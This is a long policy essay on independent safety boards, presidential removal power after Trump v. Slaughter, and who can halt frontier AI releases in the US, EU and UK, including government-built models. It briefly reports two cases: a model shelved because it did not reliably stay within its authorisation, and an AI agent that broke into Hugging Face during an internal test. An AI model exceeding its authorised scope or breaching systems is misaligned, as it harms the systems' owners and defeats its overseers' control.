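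The Chemical Safety Board does similar work at chemical plants. It can enter a site and question witnesses, but cannot fine a company or close a plant. Only the two federal bodies in the table have to answer its recommendations, so a company can ignore any it receives.

An investigation comes too late to help the people in the accident, but it can affect later decisions, because a manager who expects outsiders to read the e-mails has a reason to record objections properly. A standing board also has members whom the agency under investigation did not pick. By contrast, NASA convened the Columbia Accident Investigation Board itself and had to change the board's charter several times to answer doubts about the board's independence.

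### What acceptance rates leave out

These boards look influential by their own counts. The NTSB has issued more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967 and reports that recipients have acted favourably on over 80% of them. The Chemical Safety Board has issued about 1,000 and closed over 80%. The Department of Energy has accepted most of the nuclear board's recommendations, at least in part.

The figures give a new line in a training manual the same weight as a redesigned aircraft door. A board can also raise its rate by asking for less, and may do so without noticing if it wants to stay on good terms with an agency. A "closed" recommendation has not necessarily been carried out, because a board may close one after the recipient has refused it.

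The rates also don't account for delay. After a head-on train collision in Connecticut in 1969, the NTSB urged the use of automatic systems that stop a train when its driver misses a signal. American railways finished installing them on the required lines in December 2020, 12 years after Congress made them compulsory. The recommendation would count as a success even though preventable collisions continued for half a century.

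None of the headline rates measures how often a board's objection led to a new test, a changed plan or a later date before the system ran. That figure would be more useful for a go/no-go decision.

### Empty seats

A president can weaken a board by leaving its seats vacant, without making a decision that anyone has to defend. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) has not had all five members since before the COVID-19 pandemic (DNFSB Office of the Inspector General, 2025). It lost its quorum of three in October 2023, under President Biden (DNFSB, *Press Releases*). It regained a third member in 2024 but fell below three again when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired in January 2025.

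The two remaining members continued working, and on 10 October 2025 the Board sent the Department a report on safety at the Los Alamos plutonium facility, one of its main continuing concerns, as Shetty (2025) describes in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*. Eight days later the acting chair, Thomas Summers, finished his term, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member, with a term that runs to October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025).

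Congress had contributed to the problem. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* notes that the defence act for 2020 stopped most members from serving after their terms expired. That rule prevents a president from keeping a friendly member in place indefinitely without a Senate vote, but it also empties seats sooner when no successor has taken office.

Before he left, Summers delegated some powers to senior staff, including the power to require reports from the Department, the Exchange Monitor reported. But GAO warned that after a year without a quorum, the Board could offer "only nonbinding advice," as quoted in The Spokesman-Review. That year ended in early 2026. The Secretary never had to follow the Board's recommendations, so the main loss was the Secretary's duty to respond to them.

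Lee and the staff could still visit sites and write letters. In April 2026 she wrote to the Energy Secretary about the previous autumn's government shutdown, when the agency that runs the weapons sites had sent most of its federal staff home. According to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *FY26 Shutdown Impact and Lessons Learned* (2026), the agency's contractors kept working with nuclear materials and the Board kept watching them. Outside inspectors are especially useful when the agency's own are absent, but her letter did not require a reply, as a formal recommendation would have.

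Lowering the quorum would solve only part of the problem. For about a year and a half in 2020 and 2021, the Chemical Safety Board had a single member, who could still act for it because its quorum depended on the number of sitting members. That allowed investigations to continue, but one appointee voted alone on the findings. A better rule might let a depleted board keep issuing recommendations that require a reply, but require the full quorum for anything else.

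### Dismissals, budgets and White House review

On 5 May 2025 the White House personnel office e-mailed Alvin Brown, the vice chair of the NTSB, to end his appointment immediately. The e-mail gave no reason, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. The law allowed a president to remove NTSB members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office."

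A second member, Todd Inman, lost his post in March 2026, with more than a year and a half of his term left and over 1,000 NTSB investigations open. The White House cited reports of drinking on the job, harassment of staff and misuse of government resources (PBS News, *White House says NTSB member Todd Inman fired over alleged misconduct*, 2026). Inman denied the allegations and called his removal a "political hit job" (Funk, *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a 'political hit job'*, 2026). If the allegations were true, they would have met the legal standard for removal. A formal hearing would have protected the White House as well as Inman, because without one the public has no good way to tell misconduct from a pretext.

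In June 2025, weeks after the executive orders that set the July 2026 reactor date, Trump fired Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has far more power than the four boards because it can refuse a licence. A White House spokesperson said that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump fires Democratic commissioner of independent agency that oversees nuclear safety* (2025). That is sensible advice for the people building a reactor, but someone who has to judge whether it is safe may need to disagree with them.

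Cutting funds can also weaken oversight, as the cut to the weapons test office showed. The White House budget for 2026 proposed closing the Chemical Safety Board. Trump's first-term budgets had proposed the same, but Congress kept funding the board. Even when Congress refuses, a board that may not exist next year will struggle to recruit investigators or start a long inquiry.

The White House can also influence what an agency works on. In early 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to "regularly consult with and coordinate policies and priorities" with it, as quoted in KIOS's *Appeals court rules Trump can fire board members of independent agencies* (2025). Consultation can prevent two agencies from giving contradictory orders, but a safety board that had to coordinate its priorities this way could find reasons to put off an inquiry into a project with a presidential deadline. The public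 would then have no report from the board, even if nobody had suppressed one.

An agency can also restrict what a board sees. Defense Daily's *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites* describes a 2018 Energy Department order that sharply limited the nuclear board's access to contractors. Congress responded in the defence act for 2020 by strengthening the board's right to prompt access.

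### Trump v. Slaughter

Until 2026, members like Brown could rely on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision. It upheld a limit on the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, six of the nine justices overruled what remained of that decision. They held that Trump had lawfully fired Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, without giving any of the reasons the statute required.

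Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president. The FTC writes binding rules, penalises companies and sues them, all of which he counted as executive. He concluded that its members use the president's power, so the president must be able to remove them at will.

The ruling does not abolish independent agencies. In earlier cases of this kind, the Court struck out the limit on dismissal and left the rest of the law in force. A fixed term still sets when a member's appointment ends, but it no longer protects a member who exercises executive power from earlier dismissal. The limits on party membership also protect less than they seem to. On a five-member board with a quorum of three and at most three members from one party, a president can dismiss everyone from the other party, leave those seats empty and still have a quorum.

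The Court did not decide where executive power ends, but it distinguished enforcement from powers "of an investigative and informative nature," which may serve only to help Congress legislate. An accident investigator's powers might seem to fit the second category. Brown's lawyers had argued in Democracy Forward's *Brown v Trump amended complaint* (2025) that NTSB members exercise no substantial executive power, but Judge Dabney Friedrich dismissed his case on 31 October 2026.

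Friedrich accepted that Trump had violated the statute, according to RedState's *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim* (2026). She found the statute's limit on removing members unconstitutional because the NTSB investigates accidents, coordinates disaster responses, assists law enforcement and issues binding regulations. This is one trial judge's decision, and a higher court could treat the investigative work differently from the board's other functions. Until one does, members of similar boards should assume that a president can dismiss them.

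The Federal Reserve may be an exception. Roberts wrote that it might belong to a separate tradition going back to the first national banks, and that *Slaughter* should not be read as deciding its case. On the same day, the Court ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire, could stay in office while her lawsuit continued, according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Mondaq's *The End Of Humphrey's Executor* treats the Cook decision as an express exception. Either way, the argument depends on the history of central banking, which does not apply to safety boards.

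The reasoning may also apply to officials below board members. According to the National Law Review's *What the Supreme Court’s Slaughter Decision Means for the NLRB* (2026), the government's lawyer acknowledged that it extends to lower-ranking officers. The eight-year term of the director of Naval Reactors could face a similar challenge.

### Accountability against independence

The democratic argument for presidential control is that nobody elects a safety board, so if its members cannot be removed, voters who dislike their decisions can do nothing about them. Roberts wrote that when one elected person is responsible for the whole executive branch, the people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire." A board that delays a vaccine or a missile defence causes real losses, and its members do not have to answer to the people who bear them.

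Challenger's last launch strengthens the argument, because nobody with the authority to accept the O-ring risk had accepted it. Making a single official responsible for the risk guards against that. A board whose members are protected from removal could make responsibility unclear again by giving a president someone else to blame.

Supporters of presidential control also doubt that the experts are neutral. Justice Neil Gorsuch, in a separate opinion in *Slaughter*, recalled that William Humphrey, whose dismissal led to the 1935 case, was a former congressman with ties to the lumber industry. Accepting a risk is a political choice even when the experts are neutral. Roberts added that freeing an agency from the president tends to give Congress more influence, so an "independent" board may instead answer to a committee chairman most of the country never voted for.

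The three dissenting justices replied that Congress and presidents of both parties had accepted such boards for well over a century. Justice Sonia Sotomayor quoted the Court's 1935 point that someone who holds office at another's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence." She argued that boards covering nuclear energy, product safety and workplace safety need some freedom from partisan control, according to Mountain Media News' *High court issues split decisions on Trump’s control of executive board members*.

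The four safety boards can't forbid anything, so protecting their members from removal takes no decision away from the president. He can read a board's objection, launch anyway and answer for it. Voters can hold him responsible only if they learn what he knew, and an investigator who fears dismissal is less likely to tell them. Elections are also a slow remedy, since a president may have left office before a hidden defect causes an accident.

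A damning report shortly before a launch may stop it in practice, because no politician wants to ignore one, and a board can misuse that power. But the president has a larger audience than any board and can publish a rebuttal. The democratic argument is much stronger against an unelected body that can impose a final veto than against one that supplies facts. Friedrich's ruling on the NTSB gives the president the same control over both.

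### Protections that survive

A board's statutory duties remain in force after its members are dismissed. The Secretary of Energy must still answer a formal recommendation if a quorum exists to issue one, and the NASA panel must still send its annual report to Congress. These duties put little political pressure on a president unless a hostile congressional committee can call witnesses.

A president can still fire a board member after the board publishes a report, but readers will already have copies. A board that publishes its concerns as they arise is therefore harder to silence than one that saves them for a final report. The law can help by setting a publication date well before the decision, so that a late dismissal cannot hide the board's view.

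The remaining protection is to put some reviewers where the president cannot dismiss them. *Slaughter* leaves Congress free to set up independent bodies to help with its own work, such as GAO. The president appoints GAO's head, with the Senate's consent, for a single 15-year term, but only Congress can remove that person. The National Academies, a private body with a charter from Congress, choose their own members.

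This security limits the powers a body can hold. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. A body like GAO can therefore investigate and report, but Congress could not give it the power to refuse a launch. An American board with a veto would probably have to accept members whom the president can fire. Anyone designing a federal board for AI faces the same choice. Congress can still use both kinds of body by having a regulator decide and a separate body examine how it decided. When Hegseth cut the weapons test office, he had no power over the GAO auditors who documented the effects.

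## Who can stop a frontier AI release today

As of December 2026, the company that builds a frontier model usually decides whether to release it. Neither the United States nor Britain has a law that makes a developer get approval first. The European Commission can restrict a model in Europe, but it does not approve models beforehand. Several proposals in Congress would let an official or a judge halt a release, but they are written mainly for companies and would do much less to control a state release.

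### How developers decide

Most leading developers publish capability thresholds, which describe dangerous things a model might become able to do, such as helping an untrained person make a biological weapon. The developer commits to having certain safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches a threshold. Staff test each new model against the thresholds, and senior managers decide how to respond to the results.

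Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. The reviewers are separate from the team that built the model, but they work for the people who set the release date. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

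AI developers told British MPs in 2026 that they would not release unsafe models. But the MPs found that companies use different thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Two developers could therefore get the same test result and make opposite release decisions while each following its own policy.

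### A shelved model and a dropped pledge

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI did so because the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI made the decision itself, and no American official could have ordered it to withhold or release the model.

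Seven months earlier, Anthropic had removed a commitment that might have forced a similar decision. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped a pledge to pause development if the company did not have adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The decision was again internal. Under the rules Anthropic had published in 2024, its board approved changes to the policy and was required only to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and come closest to being outsiders.

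OpenAI held back one model but remained free to release the next. Anthropic changed a general rule, but it did so publicly, on a known date and with no particular launch at stake, which is a better way to relax a criterion than a waiver the night before a launch. The two cases therefore don't show that OpenAI is careful and Anthropic careless. There is also a serious argument for Anthropic's change, since a developer that pauses alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. But a pledge that depends on a rival's progress gives little protection when the race is close, which is when haste is most likely.

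The same exception would be even more convenient for a government project, because officials could always point to a foreign competitor, and the estimate of that competitor's lead would often come from the government's own intelligence agencies.

A check made only at public launch also cannot prevent harm that a model causes before release. In July 2026, an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began during an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

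### Federal testers without a veto

The American government's AI testers work at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the Commerce Department that until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Developers share models with it voluntarily. CAISSI can tell a company that a model is dangerous, but it cannot block the model's release.

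The centre is also in poor shape, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in. The centre has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

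Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had cited a report in The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

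Supporters of the move think it could bring the centre more attention and money. It could also get a warning to the president quickly, whereas the engineers' objection to launching Challenger never reached NASA's top officials. Critics worry that the White House could soften or suppress the centre's findings. Publishing the findings would make that easier to detect. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell whether the centre approved of a model, objected to it or never tested it.

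The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, gave no one new power to stop a release. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press called the accord voluntary in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding," but no court can enforce it. An auditor could still be useful if its reports were public, because a company would then have to explain why it had released a model despite a bad report.

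California has gone further than the federal government. Its 2025 law, SB 53, lets large developers design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose how they manage risk, and it gives public bodies a way to check. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules, since bad rules adopted early may be hard to remove. New York and Illinois have followed California's model. Disclosure helps outsiders object to a release, but it does not require the developer to delay the release while they object.

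### Brussels and London

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. Under Article 93, it can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

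A developer does not need a licence to release a model in the EU, so the Commission has to notice a problem and act, often after the model is already on sale. It can act only within the EU's market, and an order to take down published weights would not recover copies already made.

Britain has excellent testers but no comparable power. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) that the AI Security Institute "is not a regulator". It needs companies' cooperation to see models before release, and companies don't have to act when its assessment differs from theirs. As demands for regulation grow, this leaves the institute in an awkward position that Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, calls "a delicate path". If the institute publicly attacked a company's release, it might not see that company's next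 model.

The committee listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment and the lack of stronger protection for releases that cannot be reversed. It asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause risky training, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service. Ministers would decide which risks were acceptable, the institute would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits.

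That division is close to the separation NASA has tried to maintain between judging a risk and accepting it. It would have less effect on foreign models, and the committee acknowledged that firms based in the United States and China build most of the leading ones. A British ban could keep a company from offering its model in Britain but not from launching it elsewhere.

The government has not adopted the plan. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing. He also wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit in November 2027. That is also a political deadline, but it will create pressure to finish the safeguards.

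### The proposals in Congress

The main American proposals differ most in who decides and in whether the model waits during the argument.

| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger | Time limit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Warner's bill | A board inside the Commerce Department | A planned release | Access 45 days beforehand | – |
| House FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | 45 days, then 90, renewable | Agency hearing, then federal courts |
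| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Near-term risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | – | The judge rules before any halt |
| Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar talks | The government; details unsettled | A model judged unsafe | Unsettled | Federal court |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Department | A reported incident | Report due within 15 days | – |
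| Senator Markey's board | Nobody; the board only investigates | A major cyber incident | After the event | – |

Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, is the only one of these sponsors to set a fixed period for testing before launch. He proposes 45 days, so for a release on 4 July, the board would need the model by 20 May. The rule would work only if the developer then stopped changing the model, or gave the board more time after a significant change. Otherwise the board might spend six weeks testing a version that the developer would not release. In July 2026 Warner also proposed a SAFE AI Act, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the same department, would lead the testing, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

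The most detailed text is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and would place more duties on larger developers. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on a new model before or at release. "Large" developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would have to hire a licensed outside verifier with continuous access to their records.

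The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The FDA worked under a similar balancing test in 2020 and had no firm standard to defend until it added its own figures. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and could include similar figures. But the Under Secretary could raise the 10²⁶ computing threshold, not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, those models would fall outside the law until Congress changed it.

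If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A risk would count as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident would have to involve a weapon, an unsupervised attack or crime, or a model that evades control. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. If the two ran back to back, a model could stay on hold for 135 days before the Secretary needed a fresh finding.

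The official who wants to stop a release therefore bears the burden of proof, which is the reverse of NASA's written rule for its contractors. Putting the burden there is defensible for an emergency power over a private business, but it would not work for routine release decisions. A developer could release a model with ambiguous test results because nobody could show that a catastrophe was imminent.

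Anthropic has shown members of Congress a draft bill that sets a similar threshold but makes it harder to act. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that only the Commerce Department could seek a halt, by asking a federal judge in Washington, and that no other agency could suspend a model. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, a company spokesperson said the government would be able to "block or deter dangerous deployments".

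The model would be stopped only if both the department and the judge thought it should be. In the invented example used earlier, each reviewer misses 20% of unsafe models and wrongly stops 10% of safe ones. Requiring two independent reviewers to agree on a stop would let through 36% of unsafe models (1 − 0.8²), compared with 20% for one reviewer, but would wrongly stop only 1% of safe ones, compared with 10%. A company with products to sell has reason to want that tradeoff, and so does anyone who fears that an official might use the power to punish a company for its politics. The FRONTIER Act guards against the same abuse by allowing an appeal after the stop, but the model stays on hold while the court decides.

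Three senators have been negotiating a third version: Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government could also block a release, subject to challenge in federal court, but that the negotiators had not agreed how much power it should have or who should run the tests. They had published no text by mid-September, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by the end of that month.

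The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. But it covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach that prompted it.

Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, has proposed a board closer to the National Transportation Safety Board. His five-member Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations could issue subpoenas and would have to publish its findings, according to ExecutiveGov. It would also collect anonymous reports of near misses. It would have no power to regulate, so its influence on a release would depend on what managers had learned from its earlier reports.

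### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her outline of 19 November would let states keep stricter laws and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. A week later, she had not published a new bill text. Lieu, who has joined the House Democratic leadership, wants his own bill passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January.

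Senator Cruz told reporters he still hoped for a bipartisan deal on catastrophic risk in the new Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. He will no longer chair the Commerce Committee. Democrats disagree about whether to create a special AI committee, which would take AI away from committee chairs who are already drafting bills.

The larger obstacle is the president's veto. Trump has called the idea that AI could destroy the world a hoax, and in September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, notes that overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, an override would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks Congress could get some measures past the president,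 with money for CAISI as his leading candidate, by attaching them to bills that are hard to veto, such as the annual defence act.

Enforcing a power to stop releases also requires staff. *The Frontier Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, lists what the new Under Secretary's staff would have to do, including writing rules, licensing verifiers and reviewing every incident report. CAISSI's annual budget is no more than the bill's maximum penalty for violating an emergency order for one day. Without a much larger office, the Secretary would rely heavily on verifiers whom the developers choose and pay.

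### If the government builds the model

None of these arrangements would be a dependable check on a model that the federal government built for itself. Some would not apply to it, and others depend on an official who works for the president.

| Arrangement | Would it bind a federal model? | Does the decider answer to the president? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI testing | No; it has no power to stop any model | Yes |
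| White House Accord | No, only the six companies | No; each company decides |
| European Commission | Perhaps, if the model goes on the EU market | No |
| Warner's board | Doubtful unless the law names federal projects | Probably, since it sits in the Commerce Department |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably not | Yes |
| Anthropic's draft | Unclear | The judge does not; the department that must ask does |
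| Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar talks | Unsettled | Probably, if the Commerce Secretary decides |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not without large outside sales | Yes |
| Markey's board | It could investigate some incidents but not stop a release | Depends on how far a president may dismiss its members |

A government release could easily escape the FRONTIER Act's requirements because of how the bill defines its terms. A "frontier developer" must be operating in interstate or foreign commerce, which a government laboratory might not be. Even if it were, the heavier duties depend on revenue as well as spending, so an agency could spend $10 billion on a model, sell nothing and never need a safety framework, an audit or a verifier. The bill also excludes the "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. Officials could argue that any release the president had approved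 was lawful activity, and that no emergency order could therefore apply to it.

Anthropic's proposals might apply more broadly, because its framework covers a developer that meets either a revenue test or a spending test. A government project that spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research would meet the spending test, if the law treated a government agency as a developer. The Kill Switch Act would require $500 million in earnings from offering the system to others, and a model for internal government use would have no such earnings.

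A company that trained a model under a government contract could fall under the FRONTIER Act as a developer, especially if it also sold the model commercially. But the exclusion for federal activity would still exempt the government's own use, and the company might have signed away its right to decide whether to release the model. States such as California could not fill this gap, because the Constitution generally prevents them from regulating the federal government directly.

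The EU's law is broader in one respect, because its definition of a provider expressly includes public authorities. It applies when someone supplies a model as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A federal model on sale in Europe could therefore be covered, but not one that stayed inside American agencies. The law also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and many governments would describe their own models that way.

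Suppose Congress closed all these gaps and a president promised a national AI model by 4 July. To stop the release under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have to find in writing that the president's own project threatened a catastrophe, then defend the finding at a hearing. The president could dismiss the Secretary the same day. The verifier would be little safer. Verifiers would have to prove their independence from the AI industry, and Congress's auditors would report on it every year, but an Under Secretary appointed by the Commerce Secretary would license them.

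A federal judge has life tenure and would not have that problem. But under Anthropic's draft, the judge could act only if the Commerce Department brought a case, and a department committed to the president's date would not. No other agency could bring one. A court might also refuse to hear a dispute with the government on both sides.

Markey's board would cover federal civilian information systems, so it could examine an incident in which a government model damaged one. Congress can act sooner, because from January the new majorities can summon a project's officials and ask for its test results before a release, without the president's signature.

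## Building a release gate for a government-run AI project

As of December 2026, no government is publicly known to be building its own general-purpose frontier model. Public institutions have released smaller models, such as Apertus, which Swiss universities published with downloadable weights in 2025, but the most capable models come from companies. Several writers have planned or predicted a government project, and a few have worked out how such a project might decide whether a model was safe enough to use.

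### Plans for a government project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can match people at any mental task. The same year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected companies to do the work under something like a defence contract. He argues mainly that no private chief executive should command a system as powerful as a weapon, whereas courts, elections and military law have kept governments in check for centuries. He writes much more about who should be in command than about how they would judge whether a model was ready.

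In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes no position on whether the US government should take over AGI development, but asks what would make a takeover less dangerous. She proposes a series of checkpoints at which the project's technical teams would have to argue to a board of experts that it was safe to continue. Passing each checkpoint would require the agreement of a supermajority of the board, and an act of Congress would make the board's decisions binding.

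Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty for a project that the United States would run with eight allies. Each member's votes would match its share of the investment, and the United States would hold 52%. Deploying a model or releasing its weights would require two-thirds of the votes. The United States could therefore block either step alone, but to approve one it would need about 15 more percentage points, roughly the eight allies' combined share. No president could dismiss those allies, although a president could withdraw the United States from the treaty.

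Other writers expect or want a looser arrangement. *Soft Nationalization* argues that a single government project is unlikely for legal, political and practical reasons, and that the state will instead control the companies through many smaller powers. An article from the Alexander Hamilton Society takes the partnership between government and industry in the Second World War as its model. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories if investors abandon them. Officials could promise a launch date under any of these arrangements, but a law covering only government-owned models would miss some of them.

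### The Genesis Mission

The nearest existing American programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump set up by executive order in November 2025. The Energy Department leads it, and it aims to speed up research by linking government laboratories, data and computers with AI. After a year it had about 15 participating agencies (FedScoop, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*) and 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Companies have promised about $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the contributors. Genesis therefore depends partly on frontier models that companies have already built.

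The Genesis Mission already has dates. In the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the president told the Energy Secretary to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version of the platform within 270 days, or by 21 August 2026, if money was available. That wording left room to be late. A Townhall column, *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), has since suggested a harder target. It urges Trump to have Genesis cure cancer "before the end of his term" and calls this very doable.

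*The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025) points out that an executive order cannot supply new money or legal authority. Both houses of Congress rejected a White House request to give the Energy Department's AI and quantum office $1.2 billion, and in November 2026 a Senate draft included about $468 million for Genesis. Congress could attach conditions to this money now, while Genesis has no frontier model and no release date to defend.

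The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, could also recommend a gate. Trump set it up on 4 October 2026 and gave it 120 days to report, until about 1 February 2027. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), the task force is considering whether to make companies report incidents. Its remit also covers standards for advanced models and the harm that too much regulation might do, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. But its members might be slow to propose a check on the president's own project, because their findings go to the president and his chief of staff, and they include Defense Secretary Hegseth, who cut the weapons test office.

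### The Atomic Energy Commission

A government that builds a model, promises it to the public and then approves it is judging its own work. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had the same conflict of interest. It built America's nuclear weapons, and in 1954 Congress also assigned it to promote civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety.

In June 1956, the Atomic Energy Commission's committee of outside reactor experts advised that nobody yet knew enough to be sure a fast reactor planned near Detroit could run there safely. The AEC kept the advice confidential and issued a construction permit in August. Congress responded the next year by making the committee a legal requirement and requiring it to publish its reports on proposed reactors.

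The conflict also affected research. President Nixon promised in 1971 to demonstrate a new type of reactor, the fast breeder, by 1980. The AEC division developing the breeder also controlled research into the safety of ordinary reactors and treated that work as less urgent. Around the same time, small-scale tests in Idaho suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheating core. At public hearings that began in 1972, some of the AEC's own specialists testified that they had doubts about the cooling rules.

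Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, while development work and weapons plants went to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department. Safety was one motive, but after the 1973 oil embargo, politicians also hoped a separate licensing body would approve power plants faster.

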